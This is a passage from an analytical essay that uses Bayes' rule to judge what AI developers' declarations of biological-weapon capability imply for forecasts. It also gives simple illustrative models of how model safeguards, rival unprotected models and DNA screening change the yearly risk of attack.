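With the cautious developer, the figure is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.24) = 25%. The table adds a case in which the question accepts only a firm finding, which the developer makes for 30% of capable models and 2% of others:

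| Case | Declares if capable | Declares if not | Chance of a declaration | Belief after a declaration | Belief after none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 80% | 25% | 47% | 68% | 15% |
| Cautious developer | 80% | 60% | 68% | 47% | 25% |
| Firm findings only | 30% | 2% | 13% | 91% | 32% |

All three cases start from a 40% belief that the model is capable. A firm finding is nearly conclusive, but its absence lowers that belief only to 32%, so a long run of No answers on questions about CB-2 determinations would not be very reassuring.

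The possibility of late publication makes a No weaker evidence but leaves a Yes as strong as before. Suppose the first developer has only an even chance of publishing anything before the deadline. Both of its chances of declaring then halve, to 40% and 12.5%, and the overall chance of a declaration falls to about 24%. Belief after a declaration is still 68%, but belief after no declaration is now 31% instead of 15%, because the system card may only be late.

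Readers sometimes want to work backwards from a public forecast to the chance that a model is dangerous. That also requires assumptions about the developer:

P(capable) = (P(declaration) − P(declares if not)) ÷ (P(declares if capable) − P(declares if not))

Suppose forecasters give each developer a 65% chance of making a declaration. The implied chance that the first developer's model is capable is (0.65 − 0.25) ÷ (0.80 − 0.25) ≈ 73%, while for the cautious developer it is (0.65 − 0.60) ÷ (0.80 − 0.60) = 25%. A newspaper that reported either forecast as a "65% chance of a bioweapon-capable model" would be wrong.

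Once a company places new frontier models above a threshold by default, it declares capable and incapable models at almost the same rate. By Bayes' rule, another declaration then hardly changes anyone's belief about whether the model is capable.

### From a capable model to an attack

A declaration is mainly evidence of how much a model could help with the technical steps of an attack. Even if the model were certainly capable, the likelihood of an attack would also depend on whether someone wants to use a biological weapon, gains access to the model, gets past its safeguards, obtains materials and does the laboratory work. The weapon would then have to cause serious harm before anyone stopped it.

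The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert estimates of the yearly epidemic risk, 0.3% normally and 1.5% if AI matched top virologists, give a rough idea of the size of the effect. Matching virologists on a test is different from crossing the High threshold, but the figures can stand in for a world without a capable model and a world with one. Before a declaration, when belief in the capability is 40%:

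Yearly risk = 0.4 × 1.5% + 0.6 × 0.3% = 0.78%

After a declaration by the first developer raises that belief to 68%:

Yearly risk = 0.68 × 1.5% + 0.32 × 0.3% ≈ 1.1%

The estimate rises by about two-fifths, much less than the fivefold gap between the two worlds, because the declaration doesn't prove the capability and was already partly expected.

This calculation leaves out the safeguards that the developer activates. Forecasting Research Institute participants thought that mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and safeguards on AI models could bring the risk back close to its original level. If such measures reduced the risk in the capable world from 1.5% to 0.5%, the estimate after the declaration would be:

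Yearly risk = 0.68 × 0.5% + 0.32 × 0.3% ≈ 0.44%

The risk would then be lower after the declaration, even though people had become more confident that the model was dangerous. But a declaration leads only to safeguards on the developer's own model. DNA screening depends on suppliers and governments, so the declaration would account for only part of the reduction.

A Yes can accompany lower risk because the developer may have been offering a slightly weaker model with fewer protections until then. Consider a simple model of the attacks that AI adds:

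Added attacks per year = groups that try × share that get the model's help × increase in their chance of success

Suppose that two groups try each year, and that each has a 0.1% chance of success without AI. An older model, undeclared and unprotected, raises this to 0.3%. A newer model could raise it to 0.5%, but the developer declares it High, withdraws the older one and adds safeguards that stop nine groups out of ten:

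Older model: 2 × 100% × 0.2% = 0.004 attacks per year

Newer model: 2 × 10% × 0.4% = 0.0008 attacks per year

These figures are invented, but they illustrate how the conclusion depends on the safeguards. With its safeguards working, the newer model adds only a fifth as many attacks as the older one, even though it is more dangerous in the wrong hands. The safeguards have to stop more than half of the groups for the risk to fall. If thieves copied the model's weights, or someone published a reliable jailbreak, the newer model would add twice as many attacks as the older one.

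The benefit also disappears if attackers can go elsewhere. Suppose that another company still offers an unprotected model as good as the older one. The nine groups in ten that the safeguards stop can use that instead:

Added attacks = 2 × (10% × 0.4% + 90% × 0.2%) = 0.0044 per year

This is slightly more than before the declaration. Safeguards on the best model can therefore do little about the risk that weaker, freely available models already create. They mainly limit the extra risk from the best model until an unprotected model matches it.

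In a 2026 document on biodefence, OpenAI argues that access controls, monitoring and investigations of abuse can reduce misuse while allowing trusted defenders access to advanced biological capabilities. If defenders used that access to develop vaccines or detect outbreaks sooner, a more capable model could reduce the harm from attacks that did not involve AI. This is plausible, but an attacker needs to succeed only once, and defenders may need years to build and distribute what a model helps them design.

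A question about declarations can also resolve No while the risk rises. A developer might miss a dangerous capability and release the model without new protections, or the most dangerous model might be a downloadable one from a developer that publishes no biological threshold. Forecasts about Anthropic or OpenAI would not reflect either case.

Declarations about biology are also weak evidence about the overall risk from AI. The experts surveyed for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave a median chance of 62% that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Fewer expected it to come from transport accidents or from deliberate human use of AI as a weapon, which would include biological attacks. A forecast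 of "major AI harm" is therefore a poor substitute for a forecast about biological weapons, even when the same news about a declaration changes both.
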